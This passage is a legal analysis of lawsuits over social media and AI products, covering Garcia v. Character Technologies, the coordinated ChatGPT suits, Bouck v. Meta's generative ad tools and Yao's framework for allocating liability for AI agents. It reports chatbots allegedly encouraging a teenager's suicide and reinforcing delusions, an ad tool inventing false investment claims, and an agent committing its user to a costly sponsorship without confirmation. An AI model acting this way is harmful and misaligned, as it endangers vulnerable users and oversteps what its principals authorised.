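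A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, which shields services from liability for publishing other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states reversed. The court reasoned that the parents' claim did not rest on anything a user had posted, since Snap could have removed the danger without monitoring or altering messages. It said Snap had the same duty as any other manufacturer to design with reasonable care. Because the parents had claimed negligence, the judges did not have to decide whether Snapchat was a product for strict liability purposes.

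Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers faced that question in November 2023, in the federal litigation over social media addiction, which combines thousands of claims against the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. She asked whether each alleged defect was closer to tangible property or to ideas and expression, rather than classifying a whole platform as a product or a service. She compared weak parental controls to a missing lock on a medicine bottle and let product claims about them go forward, along with claims about poor age checks. But she held that Section 230 protected some other features, including the algorithms that choose what each user sees.

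A month earlier, a state judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had ruled differently in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). She rejected the product claims but let young users sue for negligence over much the same features.

Juries have since heard some of this evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. In February, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to give the companies judgment without a trial in a school district's case, and she set the first federal trial for 15 June, according to *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial* (Atkins, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled claims by state attorneys general in August. The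 verdicts show that jurors will blame an app's design for what happens to its users. They are weaker evidence that an app is a product, because Kuhl had already removed that question from the California cases.

### Recommended content and the Buffalo shooting

Design is harder to separate from expression when what a user reads harms him or leads him to harm others. In addition to the suit over the gunman's magazine lock, survivors and relatives of the victims of the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting sued Meta, Google, Snap, Reddit and other companies. They argued that the platforms were defective products because the companies had designed the apps to be addictive and the recommendation algorithms had fed a lonely teenager racist propaganda until he acted on it.

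In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appellate court voted three to two to reverse a trial judge who had let the claims proceed, and ordered the complaints dismissed. The majority reasoned that the companies would win even if their platforms were products, because Section 230 protected them if they were publishing other people's racist posts, and the First Amendment protected them if their choice of posts was their own speech. The dissenters thought the plaintiffs had plausibly challenged the design of the apps rather than the posts. In New York, two dissents on a question of law entitle the losing side to appeal to the state's highest court.

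The majority made a reasonable point about causation. If the same algorithms had addicted the gunman to cooking videos, nobody would have died, so the plaintiffs could not explain the killings without referring to the posts' content. In *Lemmon*, by contrast, the filter was dangerous whatever the picture showed. A chatbot developer would find it harder to use the first half of the majority's argument, because no other user wrote the chatbot's replies. It would have to rely mainly on the second half, the First Amendment, as the defendants in Florida did.

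### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people message chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles that users invent. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and over.

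Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, often romantically and sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He left his school basketball team and became withdrawn. A therapist who did not know about the app suspected that social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and messaged the character he loved, saying he could come home to her immediately. The app's reply encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

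His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took this account from Garcia's complaint and assumed it was true, because the defendants had moved to dismiss. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed. Section 230 plays no part in her order.

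### The service defence

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability law therefore did not apply. Garcia replied that this was an "all or nothing" approach, and that an app could have some features of a service and still be a product.

Florida's rule on strict liability comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. When a new kind of case arises, the state's supreme court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. It had already extended the rule to companies that lease goods, and to bystanders whom a product foreseeably injures. The extension to bystanders matters here because someone hurt by another person's use of a chatbot is also a bystander.

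Conway found that courts had split on whether virtual platforms were products, citing Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on one side and a California decision that Facebook was more like a service on the other. In the nearest Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The state trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than an idea expressed in it. That decision came at summary judgment, a later stage than Conway's ruling, and the injured man was not using the app.

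Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to content, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, but also to the way the company had built the app. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

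Some of the features that Garcia attacked are tied more closely to the chatbot's words than others. The fixes in this table are illustrations, and Conway did not rule on any of them.

| Alleged defect | A possible fix | Would the fix change the replies? |
|---|---|---|
| No check on users' ages | Verify age at sign-up | No, though it would exclude some users |
| No way to report a problem | Add a reporting tool | No |
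| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Add a filter that users can turn on | Yes, by blocking some of them |
| Human mannerisms, such as stuttering and "Uhm" | Train or instruct the model to write plainly | Yes, in style |
| Dots on the screen that imitate a person typing | Remove them | No |
| Characters that claim to be real people | Make every character disclose that it is a chatbot | Yes, directly |

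Garcia (2025) added to this list in testimony to the US Senate, where she also criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the order as another sign that courts may be changing their approach to software. But Conway did not explain how her reasoning applied to hosting. Users could download the app from an app store, but they could also reach the characters through a web browser, in which case Character Technologies never gave them anything resembling goods. The comparison with a water heater is weaker for a defect in how the model behaves on the company's servers than for one in an app's buttons and settings.

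### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' words were speech that users had a right to receive. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer, and she considered the company's position similar.

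But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters with computer-controlled characters in video games and with people on social media, but she thought they had not explained why the comparison was apt. Courts protect video games because games communicate ideas, and she was not sure that words "strung together" by a language model express anybody's ideas. She relied on a separate opinion in a 2024 case about social media, in which Justice Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what is hateful.

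This part of the order has attracted the most criticism. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls it plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the real uncertainty is who is speaking, and that the defendants added to the confusion by relying on listeners' rights without saying whether they were publishers themselves. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that stage, so FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked Conway to let a higher court take up the question immediately. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in a commentary that a final ruling against protection would deter companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it.

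Goldman is probably right that text can be speech even if no person composed it, because readers can still learn from it or be persuaded by it. But that wouldn't decide most cases in which users harm others. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, so a developer could not defend an email impersonating a bank by showing that the email was speech.

Instructions for violence are a harder case. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar relatives of three murder victims from suing a publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. The murderer had closely followed the publisher's book *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI developer is unlikely to concede that, so if chatbot output is speech, a plaintiff who can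 show only carelessness or a defective design would face a stronger First Amendment defence than the relatives did.

### Duty and deception

Garcia also claimed negligence. The defendants replied that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Conway agreed that nobody at the company had taken custody of Sewell.

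The judge found a duty on another basis. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers of human-like chatbots before they released one. This rule is much more generous to plaintiffs than the one New York's highest court applied to gun makers in *Hamilton*, where foreseeability alone was not enough. It also makes the form of delivery matter, because the developer of a hosted model can seldom deny that it controls the risk, while a developer that has released its model's weights can argue that it gave up control.

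Garcia's claim most closely tied to marketing was under Florida's statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices. She alleged that the company had promoted characters that claimed to be real people, and others labelled as psychologists or therapists. Conway required details of what was false and how it had misled Sewell. She found those details for the first allegation, because Garcia said Sewell had believed the characters were real, but not for the second, because Garcia had never alleged that he thought the therapist characters were licensed.

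Goldman objects that a character's reply is part of the app's content, not marketing. That fairly describes what a character writes in the middle of a story, but a label reading "Psychologist" on a menu of characters describes to customers what is on offer. Garcia had an advantage over the victims in the gun-advertising cases because records of the conversations showed exactly what Sewell had read. This claim would be less useful to someone injured by another user. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing email usually hasn't been deceived about the chatbot, and the victim has probably never seen how the developer describes it.

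### The claims against Google

Google, which had not made or distributed the app, asked Conway to dismiss it from the suit. Her ruling affects every developer whose model or computing power other companies use in their products.

Under Florida law, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Conway held that Google would not be a supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that Google staff had invented and first built the underlying model, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud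 services. Conway contrasted these allegations with a case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker had not made a company a participant in the car's design.

Goldman reads this part of the order as suggesting that any company offering a model for others to build on could be strictly liable for whatever they build. He fears that developers would respond by keeping their models to themselves. The rule is narrower than that when the only complaint is about integration. If an undressing app runs on another company's general image model, the model's developer has taken little part in the app's design unless its engineers helped adapt the model. But the other route to liability does not require participation, so if a court decided that the general model was defective because it lacked safeguards, the developer could be liable even if it had never heard of the app.

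Garcia also alleged that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies in distributing a defective product. Google argued that nobody could aid and abet a wrong that the main wrongdoer can commit unknowingly. Conway disagreed, because someone who helps a manufacturer can know about a defect even if the law does not require the manufacturer to know.

Conway required actual knowledge, as Pennsylvania does, so ignoring warning signs would not be enough. In an earlier case against Wells Fargo, a federal appeals court had inferred that the bank knew of a Ponzi scheme because its fraud investigator had quickly found unusual activity in the accounts. Conway compared that with Google's internal reports on LaMDA. Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Conway held that, if Garcia's allegations were true, a jury could plausibly infer that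 Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The evidence for that inference is indirect. Google's employees were writing about LaMDA, before Character Technologies existed, and had a general concern about how people read machine-written text. Goldman points out that either company might have addressed the problem afterwards, and that Conway could not consider evidence of this on a motion to dismiss. In the Wells Fargo case, by contrast, the investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts. A closer parallel would have been a Google employee who tested Character.AI and reported that it was dangerous for children.

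Conway's reasoning about assistance was stronger. She distinguished Google's services from the generic ones in *Taamneh*. According to Garcia, Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and fitted them to Character Technologies' needs. In this respect Google resembled the suppliers in *Atchley*, who had tailored their help to one customer. Google also had a close relationship with Character Technologies. It had accepted a convertible note as payment for its cloud services, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire its founders. Goldman suspects that the cloud services will look more ordinary once there is evidence about them.

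Google was accused of helping another company release a product, not of helping a user commit a crime. Crime victims could therefore use this theory against a supplier that knows nothing about a particular fraudster but knows that an app built on its model has no working safeguards. They could claim that the supplier helped the app's maker distribute it.

### When the words do the harm

Goldman's broadest objection is that the line between defects in the app and ideas within it is "illusory". Nobody can explain what is wrong with a chatbot app without describing what it does, which is produce text. He also argues that designing an app is a form of expression, so the First Amendment should protect design choices as much as the words. He wrote that the government could not constitutionally require age checks online, and that an app without them therefore could not be defective. The Supreme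 Court undercut that argument a few weeks later, in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. That decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for chatbots in general.

Garcia's lawyers answer that the model is the defective product. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes this as the core of the case. A chatbot imitates a lover or a therapist because a company trained and configured it to do so, and the company could have trained it differently. On this view, a particular message is evidence of how the product behaves, just as a skid mark is evidence about brakes. Garcia challenges the company's decision to release a product that would have this conversation with a child, rather than any idea the chatbot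 expressed.

This reply works well for features that are dangerous across many conversations. A character that will not admit to being a chatbot may mislead a lonely child whatever they are discussing. The reply is less convincing when a design's only fault is that it allowed one harmful answer. For example, a chatbot might explain how to load a shotgun to a man who is about to shoot someone, though the same explanation would be harmless in a reply to a hunter. The plaintiff can call the missing refusal a design defect, but a judge cannot assess that claim without deciding what the chatbot should have said.

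A plaintiff can avoid some of the difficulty by alleging defects that do not concern the wording of a reply. Joshi's complaint about the Florida State shooting does this by listing real-time risk detection and referral to a human reviewer. A system that detects an escalating series of questions and suspends the account resembles a safety switch more than an edit to a book. It still has to process the conversation, so it isn't fully separate from content, but it would leave the model's answers to everyone else unchanged.

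The choice of defect also affects causation. Age checks might have kept a fourteen-year-old off Character.AI, but they would not stop an adult from using a chatbot to defraud a pensioner. A chatbot's human mannerisms could matter if it had built up a murderer's delusions, but not if he had only wanted technical information. Conway's reasoning that harmful conversations were "only possible" because of the design is therefore too general to apply when a user commits a crime. The plaintiff needs to identify a missing safeguard that would have stopped the user from doing the harm at issue.

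### Settlement and the coordinated ChatGPT suits

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury heard it and no appeals court reviewed Conway's order. The order does not bind other judges, and Conway had expressly left the speech question open for a later stage, which the case never reached. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counts the company's settlement among the signs that the legal strategy used against social media is now reaching AI. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character Technologies went bankrupt in October after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and revenue trouble.

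The largest group of cases that could test it is in San Francisco. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to combine twelve suits against OpenAI from different California courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The combined proceeding, number 5431, is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an administrative label that does not mean a judge has found ChatGPT to be a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

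Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, which also name Microsoft as a defendant, and in August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex reported. Neither his order nor Murphy's addresses whether ChatGPT is a product. When Schulman reaches that question, he will apply California law, so Kuhl's ruling in the social media cases is a closer guide than Conway's. If he agrees with Kuhl, OpenAI would avoid strict liability but could still face negligence claims. If he follows Gonzalez Rogers and Conway, the plaintiffs will have to sort their complaints about ChatGPT feature by feature.

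On 16 October 2026, Garcia's lawyers, now called Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more suits that they expect to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The other two plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are recovering. The three suits combine product liability and negligence with a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged suicide. That last claim will be the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and intended.

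## Bouck v. Meta: AI tools that helped write fraudulent advertisements

In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors who had lost money in a stock fraud sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, alleging that its advertising software had helped the fraudsters make their advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in northern California, had to apply Section 230, the federal law that protects services that carry other people's content, to words that an AI tool had allegedly written, which Judge Conway had not done in *Garcia*. In March 2026 he held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage. He also held that a jury could find that Meta knew of the fraud, even if only software had checked the advertisements. Three months later he dismissed the suit for a different reason, so neither question reached a jury or an appeals court.

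### Who Section 230 protects

The statute's central sentence, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else. If a Facebook user defames somebody, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. AOL used this protection to avoid liability for defamatory posts in 1997, and Facebook used it to defeat a terrorism suit in 2020 (Fortune, 2025). According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, courts have widely applied the protection to fraudulent advertisements since a 2009 decision in favour of Google. It does not cover federal prosecutions or federal intellectual property claims, so Cox could not use it against the record labels.

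The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for its "creation or development". An advertiser and a website can therefore both be providers of the same advertisement, and the website then loses its protection. Every website shapes what it displays to some extent, so courts had to decide how much shaping makes a website a provider. In the *Roommates.com* case (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation using its own menus. It lost protection for those questions but kept it for a box in which users could write whatever they liked.

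Websites often reply that they only supplied a neutral tool, one that works the same way for lawful and unlawful material. This defence succeeded in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), where a mother sued a website through which her son had found the drugs that killed him. The site's discussion groups had helped users communicate, but the site had not written their messages.

Seeborg applied *Dyroff* to Meta in *Suddeth v. Meta* on the same day as his *Bouck* ruling. Financial advisers alleged that scammers had used their names and faces to promote a Chinese penny stock, and that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to the people most likely to respond. The scammers had uploaded finished advertisements. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg called Meta's targeting tools "content neutral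 on their own" and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

### Text that no user supplied

A chatbot's reply fits this scheme poorly because no other person wrote it. According to Brown's Reason magazine article *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law would not protect the company behind a chatbot.

The contrary argument is that the user still causes the content to exist. Lawyers at the firm Katten (2026) point out that a generative tool's output depends on what the user types, and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. On this view, a language model is a neutral tool, much like the discussion groups in *Dyroff*. A developer might also argue that its model only rearranges the text it learned from, which other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor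 Eugene Volokh's reply that people also form sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and that this doesn't excuse them when the result is defamatory.

The argument from user input is better, but its strength depends on the task. If a fraudster pastes in a finished email and asks a model to translate it, every false statement in the translation came from him. If he asks for a persuasive email that appears to come from a bank and the model invents a security breach, he did not supply that falsehood, even though he wanted something like it. A court applying *Roommates.com* should ask who supplied the part that made the text unlawful. The tool's equal treatment of all users matters less, because a tool can treat them alike and still write the false statement.

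Using AI to moderate content is different from using it to write, because software that decides whether to remove a post adds nothing to the post. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another judge in northern California held that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI for moderation, according to the law firm Crowell's *The Pipe Not the Posts*.

### The penny-stock fraud and the three tools

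The *Bouck* fraud began with advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering free trading lessons through "AI Investment", with daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent. People who clicked on these advertisements joined WhatsApp groups, where supposed advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 on 21 January 2025 to $7.90 on 29 January. The scammers' partners had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the victims. When the scheme became known on 30 January, the price fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

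In their complaint, the investors blamed three tools that Meta offers to advertisers. Seeborg described the tools in passages reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*. Flexible Format chooses the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will work best. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, text and other components in new ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as one for joining a WhatsApp group. The investors alleged that the scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Subramanian.

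Seeborg relied on a Reuters journalist's experiment to show what the third tool, Advantage+ Creative, could add. The journalist requested an advertisement asking people whether they were interested in making 10 per cent a week. Some of the tool's versions repeated the offer. Others urged readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", although the journalist had not mentioned a proven system. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced those words without the user's "inspiration", but considered them "the creation of Meta".

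Section 230 is a defence that the website has to establish, so the investors only needed to allege facts that put that defence in doubt. Seeborg held that they had done so by alleging that Meta's software generated text and images for the fraudulent advertisements. He distinguished *Suddeth* because the advisers in that case had not alleged that Meta helped create anything.

Seeborg also relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over advertisements that used his likeness to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss that suit because Forrest had alleged that Meta ultimately decided how the advertisements looked. Seeborg thought the *Bouck* investors had a stronger case because they alleged that Meta's software had added words and images to the advertisements as well as improving their appearance.

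That difference matters because someone can make a fraudulent advertisement more attractive without making it more false. Flexible Format and Dynamic Creative mostly arrange what the advertiser supplies, and on their own they resemble the neutral tools in *Dyroff*. The investors' best argument concerned Advantage+ Creative, but the Reuters test shows only what the tool can do, not what it did for these scammers. The most damaging falsehood was that Subramanian endorsed the scheme, and the scammers presumably supplied that themselves. To win at trial, the investors would have needed records showing which false claims in the 86 variations came from Meta's software.

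Katten objects that Seeborg did not need to call the words Meta's own creation, because a material contribution would have been enough to defeat Section 230. Katten thinks the ruling could make it easier to sue companies that offer such tools. A company that contributes to someone else's false advertisement is liable only if it knew what it was helping with, but a company that creates the advertisement can be directly liable under federal false-advertising law without proof of intent. The change would be smaller for ordinary fraud, which requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was.

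### The two theories of knowledge

The investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires knowledge of the particular wrong. Meta argued that knowing scams were common on its platforms did not mean it knew about this one. Seeborg agreed as a general rule. He also accepted that courts usually want more evidence that a company knew about a fraud when the fraud merely passed through its routine checks.

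The judge made an exception because these advertisements were "facially ridiculous". In them, a famous strategist appeared to give away stock tips through a company that did not employ her, and to promise a one-day return several times what the stock market returns in a year. He held that if the investors proved that such advertisements had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent.

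Meta replied that its review was largely automated and might miss some violations. Seeborg called this "confounding". He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance just "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass".

Under his second theory, Meta might have learned of the fraud before any review, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns. This theory is much more important for AI developers than the first, because it does not depend on a company having a review system, and every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's software.

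### Whether processing a request amounts to knowing about it

Seeborg was right that a company should not escape responsibility simply by automating a job. But his reasoning does not show that anyone at Meta knew about the fraud. If an employee looks at an absurd advertisement and approves it, a jury can infer that the employee recognised the scam, and the law normally attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer. When software approves the advertisement, no employee has knowledge that the law can attribute to Meta. Seeborg also wrote that even a cursory look would "warrant suspicion", but the claim requires actual knowledge, which is more than suspicion.

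Two law professors made related criticisms. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, argues that Meta had only general knowledge of scams, and that the ruling "penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review". She adds that if the advertisements were so ridiculous that Meta must have seen through them, Meta can question whether the investors' reliance on them was reasonable. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks Seeborg dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. He suggests that Seeborg may have had wilful blindness in mind, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects.

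Wilful blindness explains the result better, but showing it requires evidence about the people at the company. A company that reviews billions of advertisements may automate the work because nobody could do it by hand. In a separate suit against Meta, Santa Clara County cites internal documents first reported by Reuters and alleges that the company set "revenue guardrails" limiting how strictly it policed fraudulent advertisers, according to American Banker. If that is true, managers decided how much fraud to tolerate, which is much stronger evidence of wilful blindness than the use of software.

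It also matters what the software did with the advertisement. A program that only resizes a picture has not assessed whether the picture is fraudulent. But a filter might give an advertisement a 95 per cent probability of being a scam and let it through because employees had set the threshold for blocking at 99. Meta would then have a warning about that particular advertisement, and its employees would have decided in advance to ignore such warnings. A judge might still call that recklessness rather than knowledge. Actual knowledge is easier to show when software sends the case to a member of staff, as allegedly happened with flagged accounts in some of the suits against OpenAI.

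*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts could treat how an AI system operates as evidence about the people who built and deployed it, without treating the software as if it had a mind. The system's ability to predict a harm would help show what those people could foresee, and its safeguards would help show how careful they were. In *Bouck*, this approach would support a finding that Meta could have detected the scam cheaply, because software that can write an investment advertisement can probably also recognise an implausible one. That would be useful evidence of negligence, but it would not prove that anyone at Meta knew about this fraud.

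Courts can hold a company responsible for what its software does without deciding that the company knows whatever the software processes. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. That ruling concerns who performed an act, whereas aiding and abetting a fraud also requires knowing about the fraud.

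If Seeborg's second theory were applied consistently, the developer of a hosted chatbot would be treated as knowing of every crime that a user clearly described to the chatbot. A claim of aiding and abetting would then need little more than a chat log and a harmful answer. State courts may eventually accept that result, since a chatbot that composes the fraud is much less passive than the platform in *Taamneh*. But it would nearly abolish the knowledge requirement for hosted models, a consequence Seeborg did not discuss. The developer of an open-weight model would not know of the same crime, because the user's own computer would have processed the request.

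### Negligence and purely financial losses

The negligence claim also survived. Seeborg treated the case as misfeasance, holding that the investors did not need to show a special relationship with Meta because they had alleged that it "did more than just sit idle". Any developer whose model writes part of a fraud would face the same argument.

Meta also invoked the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for financial harm without physical injury or property damage. Seeborg understood the rule's purpose as keeping contract disputes out of tort law. The investors had accepted Meta's terms of service, but those terms did not oblige Meta to police fraud, so he saw no contract dispute and let the claim proceed.

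Volokh thinks this was probably wrong, though he invited readers to correct him. He cites the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), in which the California Supreme Court applied the rule to local businesses that had no contract with the defendant. They had lost trade after a gas leak, and the court refused to let them recover it through a negligence claim. On that reading, the lack of a relevant contract does not exempt the investors from the rule, and they would need some other exception.

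If Volokh is right, many people defrauded with an AI model's help could not sue its developer for negligence in California, because their losses are only financial, as when a pensioner sends her savings to a fake bank. This rule would not affect victims of a shooting or a poisoning, because they have physical injuries.

### What has happened since March

The March ruling decided only a motion to dismiss, so nobody proved that Meta's tools had written any of the false claims. On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed the suit because of the same allegation that had defeated Section 230, that Meta had helped create the advertisements. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA), passed in 1998, stops investors from using state law to bring large class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of listed shares. Meta argued that SLUSA applied because, if it had helped create the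 advertisements, the investors were suing over its own false statements, which had led them to buy shares. Seeborg agreed in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). The investors had replied that the advertisements only drew them into chat groups and did not mention the stock, but he held that they could not blame the advertisements for their losses while denying that the advertisements had mattered to their purchases.

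The judge left the investors free to sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are much harder to plead. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits against Meta on the same ground as he did, and the investors in those cases appealed in August, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email would not face this obstacle, because she bought no shares.

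Guidance from the Ninth Circuit on Section 230 may take years. The court held on 10 August, in a case brought by state attorneys general and others, that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling denying it the statute's protection. Companies must now wait to appeal such rulings until the trial court has finished with the case, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs. *Forrest* had reached the exchange of evidence by June. Goldman told American Banker that he considered *Forrest* and *Bouck* outliers. In *Suddeth*, the advisers amended their complaint, and Meta moved to dismiss it again on 21 May, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

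A suit against xAI may test the statute on facts less favourable to the defendant. According to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026), three Tennessee teenagers allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. If so, Grok produced the part of each picture that made it unlawful, and xAI would struggle to argue that a user had provided that part.

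### Sorting the steps of an interaction

Seeborg treated Meta's tools as a group, although some added much more to an advertisement than others. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a more precise method, designed mainly for AI agents. Courts would use a log of what the user asked and what the system did to classify the particular step that caused the harm.

| Type of interaction | How it works | Yao's example | Who would mainly be liable |
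|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Ordinary text editing | The developer only if the tool is defective or lacks warnings |
| Joint planning, with the AI acting | The user sets a goal and the AI system chooses the means | An agent asked to find a speaking slot at Davos committed its user to a 24,000-franc sponsorship | The developer or deployer, if it allowed risky steps without confirmation |
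| Joint planning, with the user acting | The AI system makes a recommendation and the user carries it out | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | The user or the developer, depending on how clearly the interface showed uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The AI system pursues an aim that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot moved towards encouraging self-harm | The developer, under strict products liability |

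Yao takes these rules from the law on people who work together. When an agent chooses the means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is not usually liable for how the job is done. Since an AI system cannot pay damages, liability passes to the company that built or deployed it. Autonomous drift resembles a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer is no longer liable. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift, which requires a court to accept that the software is a product.

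A court would distinguish joint planning from drift by asking whether the user had set a goal and whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act. It would also ask whether the user's permissions covered the act, and whether the system had asked for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect other people.

In *Bouck*, a scammer who wrote his own text and used the software only to change the background would have been using it as a pure tool. If he had asked for an advertisement promising high returns and the software had added a claim about a "proven system", that step would have been joint planning, because the software chose how to achieve his goal. It would not have been drift, because the added claim served his purpose.

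Yao's safeguards are less useful against a dishonest user. Yao would require agents to obtain confirmation before risky steps, which protects someone like the man whose agent agreed to the sponsorship, but a fraudster would approve the advertisement. Most of Yao's examples involve users with lawful aims, and the framework does not settle when a company gains knowledge by processing a request. AB 316, a 2025 California statute that Yao cites, does not settle this either. It stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, but it does not relieve the plaintiff of proving what the company knew.

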